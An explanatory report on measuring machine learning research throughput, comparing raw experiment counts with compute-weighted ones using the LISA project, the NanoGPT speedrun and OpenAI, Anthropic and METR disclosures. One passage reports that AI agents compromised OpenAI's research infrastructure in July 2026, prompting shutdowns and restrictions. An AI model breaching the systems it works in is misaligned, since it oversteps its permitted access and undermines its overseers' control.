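# Compute-weighted experiment counts for comparing machine learning research throughput

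## Why counting experiments can mislead

A compute-weighted experiment count measures how much experimental work a machine learning group does in a given period. It adds up the group's training and testing jobs, giving each a weight that depends on how much computation it used, whereas a plain tally counts every job equally. The choice of measure matters because AI developers now use AI systems in their own research and cite the number of experiments their staff run as a sign that the research is speeding up. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter but warned that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret.

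Experiment counts can mislead in large part because experiments vary so much in size. The same count may include a job that finishes in under two minutes on eight chips and one that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months.

### Runs, experiments and units of compute

Researchers train a machine learning model with a program that feeds examples to a neural network and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

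A run is one training or evaluation job launched with a fixed configuration. An experiment is one or more runs meant to answer a single question. In a sweep, researchers launch many runs that differ only in a few settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. In an ablation, they compare runs with and without one component to measure its effect. Either may include repeats that differ only in the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the parameters' starting values. Researchers use these repeats to see how much of the difference between two runs is due to chance.

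Even when all runs are the same size, the count depends on whether one counts experiments or runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new component helps, so they train the model with and without it, try eight learning rates for each version and repeat everything with three seeds. That is one experiment but 48 runs. A colleague who skips the sweep and the repeats answers the same question with two runs, though less reliably.

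The size of a run has two common units. A GPU-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour, whatever the chip and however busy it is. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. For training, a rule of thumb gives the number of FLOP:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four. A model with 124 million parameters and a training text of one billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × 10⁹ ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, used parameter count and dataset size to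 estimate 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

The rule fits best when a model uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design and use only a fraction of their parameters per token, so for those one counts only the active parameters. The rule also omits the text a model generates during reinforcement learning, when it learns from scores on its own attempts.

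### The spread of run sizes

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. This reduced the compute for a run from 6 GPU-hours to 0.19, or from about $12 to about $0.40 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

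Frontier-scale runs, which use as much compute as a developer's largest current models, are at the other extreme. Developers seldom publish the details of these runs. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI used satellite imagery of the data centre and other evidence to estimate that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends gives 86 million GPU-hours and multiplying the high ends gives 396 million, with a geometric mean of about 185 million. The GPT-4.5 run was therefore between 450 million and 2 billion times as large as the fastest speedrun, with a central estimate of roughly a billion.

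A comparison in FLOP gives a similar result. Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run as of mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 is rated at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, so eight of them at full rated speed could perform about 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations in 1.43 minutes. Real runs fall well short of rated speed, so Grok 4's training used at least 700 million times as much compute as the 1.43-minute run.

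A raw count gives the speedrun and the frontier run equal weight. Weighting by GPU-hours creates the opposite problem, because the speedrun then counts for almost nothing. Yet the third record in the contest introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), and METR notes that the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it. The seventh record came from upgrading a software library. Researchers can learn very different amounts from runs of similar size, and a tiny run can produce a result that is useful at a scale thousands of times larger, though METR cautions that many small-scale gains may not carry over.

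The contest's history also leaves out every attempt that didn't set a record, so nobody can tell from it how many failed runs it took to get the 77 successes.

### A complete tally from 2019

Researchers seldom publish the full logs of a project. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of all the training behind LISA to find out how much money and energy it takes to develop a model. LISA is a 2018 model that analyses the grammar of sentences and identifies who did what to whom.

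Over 172 days, the LISA project launched 4,789 jobs in 123 small grid searches, each trying every combination of a few chosen settings. The shortest job lasted 3 minutes, which suggests it crashed, and the longest lasted 9 days. The jobs used 9,998 GPU-days in total (about 240,000 GPU-hours), equivalent to about 60 GPUs running continuously for half a year. The paper gives the average job length as 52 hours, but dividing total GPU time by the number of jobs gives 50.

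Training a single model took 120 GPU-hours, which would have cost $52 to $175 in the cloud. The whole project took 2,000 times as many GPU-hours and would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, so someone who saw only the published model would have missed nearly all the computing behind it.

The same half-year of work can be counted as 4,789 runs or as 123 sweeps, which average 39 runs each. The raw count gives the three-minute crash the same weight as the nine-day job, even though the job lasted more than 4,000 times as long.

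Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a contrasting campaign, in which two AI coding agents spent two weeks improving the optimizer in a version of the speedrun. They launched about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of H200 time. The H200 is a later relative of the H100. The last three rows below are ratios of the published totals.

| | LISA project (Strubell and colleagues) | Agent campaign (Prime Intellect) |
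|---|---|---|
| Duration | 172 days | about 14 days |
| Runs | 4,789 | about 10,000 |
| GPU-hours | about 240,000 | about 14,000 |
| GPU-hours per run | 50 | 1.4 |
| Runs per day | 28 | about 710 |
| GPU-hours per day | about 1,400 | about 1,000 |

The agents completed about 26 times as many runs per day as the LISA team, but used roughly 0.7 times as many GPU-hours per day. They would be far ahead again if compute were counted in FLOP, because one H200 can perform on the order of a hundred times as many operations per second as the older LISA project's chips. The two projects had different aims, so none of these ratios shows which got more done.

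### How OpenAI's compute divided in 2024

Training the LISA model once took one two-thousandth of the project's GPU time. At a company that trains frontier models, the final run takes a much larger share of the compute, but still a minority.

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch started from press reports of the company's finances, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which put research compute for 2024 at $2 billion. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

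Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, those that directly produced released models. To allow for the delay between training and release, it used models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the days of training and the rental price per chip per day. For the others, such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, it estimated the training FLOP and converted that to dollars.

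The final runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending as later restated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that, since it cost about $390 million at the middle of Epoch's ranges. A raw count would include it as one run.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The financial figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter are projections. The two-year assumption is a guess, but the result depends fairly little on it. If research compute were $1 billion instead of $2 billion, the final runs' share would rise only to about 12%. A larger problem is that the other 90% covers everything except the final runs. It includes trial runs at many scales, but also the generation of synthetic training data, basic research and the training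 of models that OpenAI never released. It is therefore only an upper limit on spending on experiments.

Denain and Wu tested whether OpenAI was unusual. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. The final runs of their released models accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and it drops to about 12% without that model family. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because they tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. Jobs fail, and machines sit idle between them.

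Two later figures for OpenAI do not separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds that OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference that year, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024.

Developers spend so much before the final training run because that run is long and costly, and they want to be sure of the algorithm before committing to it. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas called experiments essential for this reason in a podcast remark that appears in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If most R&D compute goes to this preparatory work, whatever makes research faster must act largely on it, which is the reason to measure it.

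### Throughput as a sign of research speed

Ideally, we would measure how quickly research produces better AI. But those results arrive late, and their causes are hard to separate because a new model's gains may come from better methods or simply from more chips. METR's *Q* (2026) looked for changes in the trend of public discoveries, with January 2026 as the likely turning point. It found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical discoveries somewhat, with no dramatic change in discoveries of optimizations. But AI developers may well be making discoveries they keep private, which public records would miss.

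Throughput is the amount of experimental work done per unit of time. It is an intermediate measure, between the resources that go into research and the results that come out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An experiment count measures activity in the third stage. A developer can get the count from its own job logs every week, and it should change soon after AI agents begin to write and launch experiments. But it doesn't measure whether the ideas were good or the analysis was sound.

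Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, but none is an experiment count. The two closest are the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which is a result of research, and the split of compute among research activities, which describes how a developer uses a resource. A good throughput measure would track the work that turns that resource into results.

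A raw count of experiments can mislead if AI changes the mix of runs. Suppose a team has 1,000 GPU-hours a month and spends them on ten tests of 100 hours each. AI agents then make short tests easy to set up, and the team switches to nine of the long tests and a hundred that take one hour each. The raw count rises from 10 to 109, while total compute stays at 1,000 GPU-hours. Measured by the number of tests, the team has sped up roughly elevenfold, but measured by compute, it hasn't sped up at all. Which measure is closer to the truth depends on what the team learned from the hundred short tests.

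That leaves open whether the raw count, total compute, or a weighting in between best tracks what researchers learn from their runs, and how much of a claimed AI-driven speedup remains when the weighting changes.

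## What AI developers report about their experiments and compute

An outsider would need a list of a real developer's runs, and the compute each one used, to see how the choice of weighting affects that developer's measured throughput. OpenAI and Anthropic released figures on the pace of their research in September 2026, but only as summaries. OpenAI reported how the number of experiments had changed, and Anthropic reported how it had divided its compute. Nobody can convert one into the other without knowing how large the experiments were.

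### OpenAI's experiment count

OpenAI reports that its number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company notes that use of Codex, its coding agent, also increased during the rise, but that its available compute had grown a great deal since 2025. The extra experiments could therefore come from AI's help, more chips or smaller runs, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

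OpenAI also doesn't define "experiment". The term might mean a single job or a whole sweep, so the learning-rate test described earlier could count as 48 experiments or as one. The text of the report gives no run sizes and no absolute number of experiments, so readers can't tell whether the typical experiment was larger or smaller in August 2026 than in January 2025.

A definition also has to specify how to count failures. A job may crash at once because of a typing error, or stop halfway when a chip breaks and then restart. OpenAI reports that its staff find coding agents especially good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. Agents could raise or lower the count. Those that catch mistakes before launch reduce the number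 of failed jobs. But an agent that launches a job, reads the error message and tries again may log ten failures before one run works, and a count that includes them partly measures the agent's mistakes.

The ratio's denominator is the number of active experimenters, presumably people who ran at least one experiment in the period. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the two groups differ. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described the record as one for experiments per researcher.

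Experiments per researcher and experiments per active experimenter can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 40 run ten experiments each in a month. That makes 400 experiments, or four per researcher and ten per active experimenter. If coding agents then allow 20 more people to run four experiments each, the total rises to 480 and the number per researcher to 4.8, but the number per active experimenter falls to eight. Conversely, if occasional experimenters stop running experiments, the number per active experimenter rises even though nobody has done more.

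An average can also hide large differences between researchers. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If experiments are as unevenly spread as agent use, a small group of researchers with many agents could account for most of the recorded experiments.

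Other figures in the same report make it more plausible that agents contributed. Before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of research activity, using a classification from Epoch AI, and found that every category had grown since January. Run monitoring was among the categories that grew notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. But over six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

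OpenAI expects the pace of research as a whole to rise less than these figures do. An idea improves a model only after researchers have designed it, built a way to evaluate it, tested it at scale, caught the bugs and merged it into a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. As agents take over the easier steps, the harder ones take up more of researchers' time, and compute may become scarcer relative to everything else. A team could then run many more experiments and still wait as long as before for the few large tests that decide what goes into the next model.

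In its second report, from November 2026, OpenAI sorted its measures into inputs, process and outputs. It classed research experiments as outputs, along with lines of code changed and a capability index called the OpenAI ECI. Researchers can produce more code and run more experiments without learning anything, whereas a capability index should rise only if the models get better. Using the experiment count to measure research results assumes that the average experiment is as useful as it used to be.

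### A steady total with different work inside it

Counting compute instead of experiments also leaves something out, as a disruption at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 clearly shows.

On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the isolated software environments used in training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. On 7 August the company limited researchers to running one model, Astra, in higher-security environments, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities as defined in OpenAI's safety policy.

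In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. The total GPU allocation for the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed was largely unchanged.

The company gives only percentages, but together they reveal the proportions. If A is the Astra-class allocation before the change and B is the allocation to all other models, then:

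0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

By this derivation, Astra-class models had about 25% of the allocation before the restrictions and about 11% after. Roughly 13% of all the GPUs in the analysis moved from Astra to other models within a week, while the total dropped by about 2%.

A throughput index based on total compute would therefore have shown almost no change, even though researchers could no longer do much of the work they had chosen for those chips and had switched to something else. OpenAI had heard from staff who were finding other uses for compute that the new rules had freed. These replacement projects were probably less valuable to the researchers on average, since they had not been the first choice the week before, but GPU-hours don't measure that difference.

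The effect on an experiment count is harder to predict. If experiments on other models use fewer GPUs than experiments on Astra, the same chips could run more of them, so the safety restriction would raise the count. Fortune dates the record in experiments per person to mid-August, shortly after the move. OpenAI doesn't connect the two, and the reinforcement learning jobs in this analysis may be only a small part of its experiments. Still, the timing is a reason not to attribute the August figure to coding agents alone.

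The episode also shows that OpenAI can weight its runs by compute. The company says that most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning runs between 20 July and 6 August, measured by GPU allocation, were meant to test safety and security improvements. A run on many GPUs therefore counted for more than a run on a few. OpenAI did not weight its figure for experiments per active experimenter in this way.

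### Anthropic's compute shares

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies measure how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the companies allocate compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor such metrics with access similar to its internal risk teams'.

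EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research and development used about 12%. The two shares may overlap because AI agents can do safety research.

Neither share shows how many experiments Anthropic ran. Suppose that one group of runs uses a share c of the compute, and that its runs are on average r times as large as the others. Its share of the number of runs is then:

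share of runs = c ÷ (c + r × (1 − c))

If safety runs are the same size as other runs, they make up 6% of the runs as well as 6% of the compute. If they are a tenth of the size, they make up 39% of the runs, and if they are twice the size, they make up 3%. Similarly, AI-driven work uses 12% of the compute but would make up 58% of the runs if its runs were a tenth of the size of the rest. These size ratios are invented, but the example shows that 6% of the compute is weak evidence of how much safety research Anthropic does, especially if many safety questions can be answered with small runs.

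A share also does not show growth in the underlying compute. If Anthropic doubled its research compute and AI-driven work stayed at 12%, the compute behind that work would have doubled with no change in the published figure. A single week may also be unusual. If the total includes the training of new models, a large training run that week would lower both shares, even if safety researchers and AI agents did the same work as the week before.

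Shares of compute are enough for the kind of policy Anthropic discussed. According to EconoTimes, its examples included reserving some compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Measuring research speed instead requires the amount of compute at more than one date.

### METR's inside view of Anthropic

An evaluator with access to a company's internal data could in principle see the runs themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026),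 in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

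METR measured results using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

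Throughput measures are appealing partly because these ranges are wide. A developer releases only a few new models a year, so a growth rate based on their scores is estimated from few data points.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and again stressed the uncertainty. Outsiders have limited means of checking this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Detailed records of experiments could be redacted for the same reason, because they would show competitors which ideas a company was testing and how many resources it was committing to each. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could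 be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

The disagreement that followed was about compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without compute, and that compute is of little use without ideas to test. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company therefore has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well, and part of the acceleration then comes from the added compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration drops below 50% once one accounts for this.

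To illustrate, Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress in software depends on research labour (human and AI together) and on research compute:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents determine how much each input matters. Suppose progress has become 1.9 times as fast. If compute stayed constant, effective labour must have grown to about 3.2 times its earlier level, since 3.2^0.55 ≈ 1.9. If compute grew in step with labour, both need to have grown to only 1.9 times their earlier levels, so the same benchmark results imply a much smaller contribution from AI. Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

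The dispute is partly about whether to credit AI with the acceleration that came from added chips, if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers able to use them. Tadepalli counts that acceleration separately and concludes that the result favours regulation that restricts research compute. Even under an agreed rule, estimating AI's share requires the growth of Anthropic's research compute over the same period, which can't be worked out from the shares for one week in July.

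### Metrics that would fill the gaps

Several of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would help to interpret an experiment count. They consider three of these relatively easy for companies to collect: the number of researchers, the distribution of compute among activities, and the capital share of research spending, which is the part spent on capital such as chips rather than on labour. If AI replaces human labour in research, that share should rise. A fourth metric, how researchers spend their time, would take more effort to track.

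Chan and colleagues' other metrics include tests of AI systems on research tasks, randomised trials that compare people with AI, and surveys in which staff estimate how much AI helps them. For oversight, they suggest recording incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process and listing AI agents' permissions. They stress that no single metric is reliable, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses.

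If OpenAI published the number of experiments it ran and their total compute, anyone could calculate the average compute per experiment and see whether it was shrinking. With the number of researchers, they could also calculate how much experimental compute was available per researcher. But an average would not show the spread of run sizes, which was very wide in the LISA project. Any weighting between a raw count and total compute depends on that spread, so it requires the sizes of individual runs or at least the number of runs in each size band.

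Commercial secrecy limits how much detail developers publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of the compute distribution and the capital share, perhaps publishing only industry totals. These totals would protect individual companies, but they would not show whether one developer had sped up while another had slowed down. Chan and colleagues also encourage outside organisations to estimate the distribution from public sources, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

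*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal for verifying that AI companies have agreed to slow down and are doing so. Each company would keep a database of every job run on its chips and the GPU-hours it used. For research jobs, the database would also record the owner, chip type, time, code and datasets. The company would then convert the GPU-hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs by whether they contribute to more capable AI.

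Such a database would hold nearly everything needed to compare weightings. The number of research entries would give the raw count, and the GPU-hours would give the weights. Each entry would also identify any AI agent that started the job, so an analyst could see whether agents launch more runs than people do, and whether those runs are smaller. Grouping runs into experiments would still be hard, because the list of fields doesn't include the question a run was meant to answer, though the owner, code and datasets would give some clues.

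The public would see much less. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure about every two weeks, which an outside auditor would verify. In their invented example, research that advances capabilities takes 64% of a company's compute, other research 4%, serving customers 21%, and classifiers that check for misuse 4%, while 7% sits idle. Counting idle chips separately matters because a company could otherwise appear to do more research by installing chips it had not yet used.

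The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classified as not advancing capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. This method suits an auditor who wants to find a large project hidden in the wrong category. It would give a poor picture of ordinary experiments, since a project with 100 times the compute of another would be roughly 100 times as likely to appear.

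Dean and Larsen point out that companies could manipulate such figures without outright lying, for example by running work on computers outside the scope of the disclosure or by misclassifying it. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. An experiment count would be even easier to manipulate, because splitting one job into ten raises the count tenfold but leaves GPU-hours about the same.

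The table compares the published figures with the two proposals.

| Source | What it covers | Unit | Run size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Experiments by active experimenters since January 2025 | Experiments per person | Not given |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning on Astra-class and other models | Percentage change in GPU allocation | Not given; split by model class |
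| Anthropic, September 2026 | Safety work and AI-driven work, 13–20 July 2026 | Percentage of research compute | Not part of the measure |
| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier growth rate | Not part of the measure |
| Epoch AI on OpenAI, for 2024 | Final training runs and other research compute | Dollars | Estimated for final runs only |
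| Chan and colleagues, proposal | Compute distribution, headcount and capital share | Shares and number of people | Not the focus; compute split by activity |
| Dean and Larsen, proposal | Everything that runs on a company's chips | GPU-hours, converted to a common chip | In the internal database; the public would see shares |

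## Ways to measure the size of a run

An analyst must choose a unit before weighting runs by size. A developer's job log may contain enough information to express each run's size in GPU-hours, FLOP, parameters or dollars, but these units can rank the same two runs differently. Sizes measured in some of these units also change when the developer buys faster chips, even if its experiments stay the same.

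Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, made an early proposal for researchers to report the computing behind a result along with its accuracy. They summarised the cost of a result, R, as:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the compute needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments that researchers run to tune settings such as the learning rate. E × D is roughly the size of one run, so doubling the number of runs adds as much to the total compute, E × D × H, as doubling the size of each.

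Schwartz and colleagues called the formula a simplification, because some settings change the compute used per example and a run may go through the data more than once. The formula also treats all runs as equally large. Runs in a real log differ in size, so an analyst has to measure each one before adding them up with one of the formulas in the next section.

### GPU-hours and H100-equivalents

GPU-hours are the easiest unit to log, because the software that assigns jobs to chips already records how many chips each job occupied and for how long. But they don't account for chip speed. If a developer replaced its chips with ones three times as fast, it could repeat last year's experiments in a third of the GPU-hours, and an index measured in GPU-hours would show a slowdown.

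Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. (Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits.) Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as 0.66. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses 16-bit performance (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). Epoch applies the method to whole fleets, but the same factors work for single jobs, so 100 hours on a GB200 count as 253 H100-equivalent hours.

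Converting GPU-hours from one chip to another can give very different results depending on the number format. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports GPU-hours for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers trained the models on H100s but generated synthetic data on AMD's MI250X, which has two processors in one package. The paper counts each processor as a GPU and lists 4.9 million hours for them, separately from the H100 hours because the two aren't comparable. AMD rates each processor at about 192 trillion operations per second in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The 4.9 million hours therefore convert to about 940,000 H100-equivalent hours at 16-bit speeds but only about 470,000 at 8-bit speeds.

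H100-equivalents are also based on peak speeds, which real jobs don't reach. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives typical utilisation in language model training as 20% to 60% of peak speed.

### FLOP

Schwartz and colleagues recommended counting operations because the count doesn't depend on the hardware, which allows fair comparisons between laboratories and years. Running time and electricity use vary with the chip, and carbon emissions vary with both the chip and the local power supply. They conceded that two implementations of the same model can need different amounts of arithmetic, and that an operation count ignores memory use.

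The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate FLOP. One is the rule introduced earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens. The other starts from hardware time:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

The European Commission calculates about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, using a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and assuming 50% utilisation. At 25% utilisation, the total would be half as large.

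Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. Such errors hardly matter for ranking runs that differ in size by a factor of a million. But if a developer switched methods between two dates, the switch could look like a 40% speedup or hide a real one.

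### Model size

Parameter count is simple to log, but it doesn't reflect how long training lasted. In two examples from the Commission's guidelines, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens needed about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens needed 7.5 × 10²². Weighting by parameters would count the second run six times as heavily as the first, although it used little more than half the compute.

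For mixture-of-experts models, the analyst must also choose between total and active parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 20 billion of them for each token would weigh 20 times as much by total parameters as by active ones. Only the active parameters affect the FLOP count, but the total determines how much memory the model needs, and therefore how many chips a test requires.

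### Dollar cost

Multiplying a run's GPU-hours by a rental price gives its cost in dollars, which changes with the market. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s through 2024, which would have made an identical run roughly a quarter cheaper. Large developers often pay less than the market price because they sign long contracts.

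A rule that measures runs by their cost can specify which date's prices to use. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, developers would have calculated that cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. This works for a single model, but an index that compares several years would need one constant price for each chip type. Otherwise, it would mix changes in research with changes in rental prices.

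Estimating chip counts from spending is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 as 384,000 H100-equivalents based on its data centres' power supply, but 506,000 based on its cloud spending. For the end of 2025, the two methods agreed to within about 6%.

Dollar figures may also include the AI agents that write and launch the experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. An index that included this spending could rise sharply even if the researchers trained no additional models. OpenAI's median researcher spent $600 a day on agents in August 2026, at list prices, which would pay for about 1,500 of the fastest speedruns. It is therefore safer to record agents' inference separately from the compute for the runs.

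Cost and compute can also diverge for reasons unrelated to prices. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that text written by people is expensive but needs no compute, while machine-generated text is cheap but needs a lot. Dollars are still convenient for comparing the work of people and agents, and METR's expenditure horizon (explained in a later section) uses them.

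### One run in four units

The table compares a hypothetical run on Nvidia's older A100 and on the H100. The run trains a model with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The calculations use the 16-bit peak speeds from the Commission's examples, 300 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100. The assumed rental prices are $1.20 and $2 an hour, respectively. The last column shows the same run on H100s with less efficient code.

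| | A100, 40% utilisation | H100, 40% utilisation | H100, 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| GPU-hours | 1,389 | 421 | 562 |
| H100-equivalent hours | 421 | 421 | 562 |
| Cost | $1,667 | $843 | $1,123 |

Moving to the newer chip cuts GPU-hours by 70% but cost by only half, because an hour on the H100 costs more. Converting to H100-equivalents removes the difference between the chips but not the difference in utilisation, so the inefficient run looks a third larger than the efficient one. Parameters and FLOP are the same in all three columns, but the parameter count would also stay the same if the run used ten times as much text.

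FLOP is therefore the best of these units for judging whether two ordinary training runs are the same size. GPU-hours, preferably converted to H100-equivalents, are better for measuring how much of a limited supply of chips a run took from other experiments.

### Runs that the training formula misses

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token leaves out the compute used to generate attempts, or rollouts, during reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so if the model trains once on everything it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the total FLOP.

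Generating answers can take most of the time in a reinforcement learning run, because the model writes one token after another and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91% of reinforcement learning time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The share varies with the size of the model, the task, and the number and length of attempts per problem, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

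The Olmo 3 ledger can be used to compare units. Reinforcement learning for the larger, 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 68,500 GPU-hours for generation and 27,400 for training on 18.7 billion tokens. Generation used 71% of the GPU-hours and nearly 90% of the energy, but only about 25% of the FLOP, assuming the model generated each training token once.

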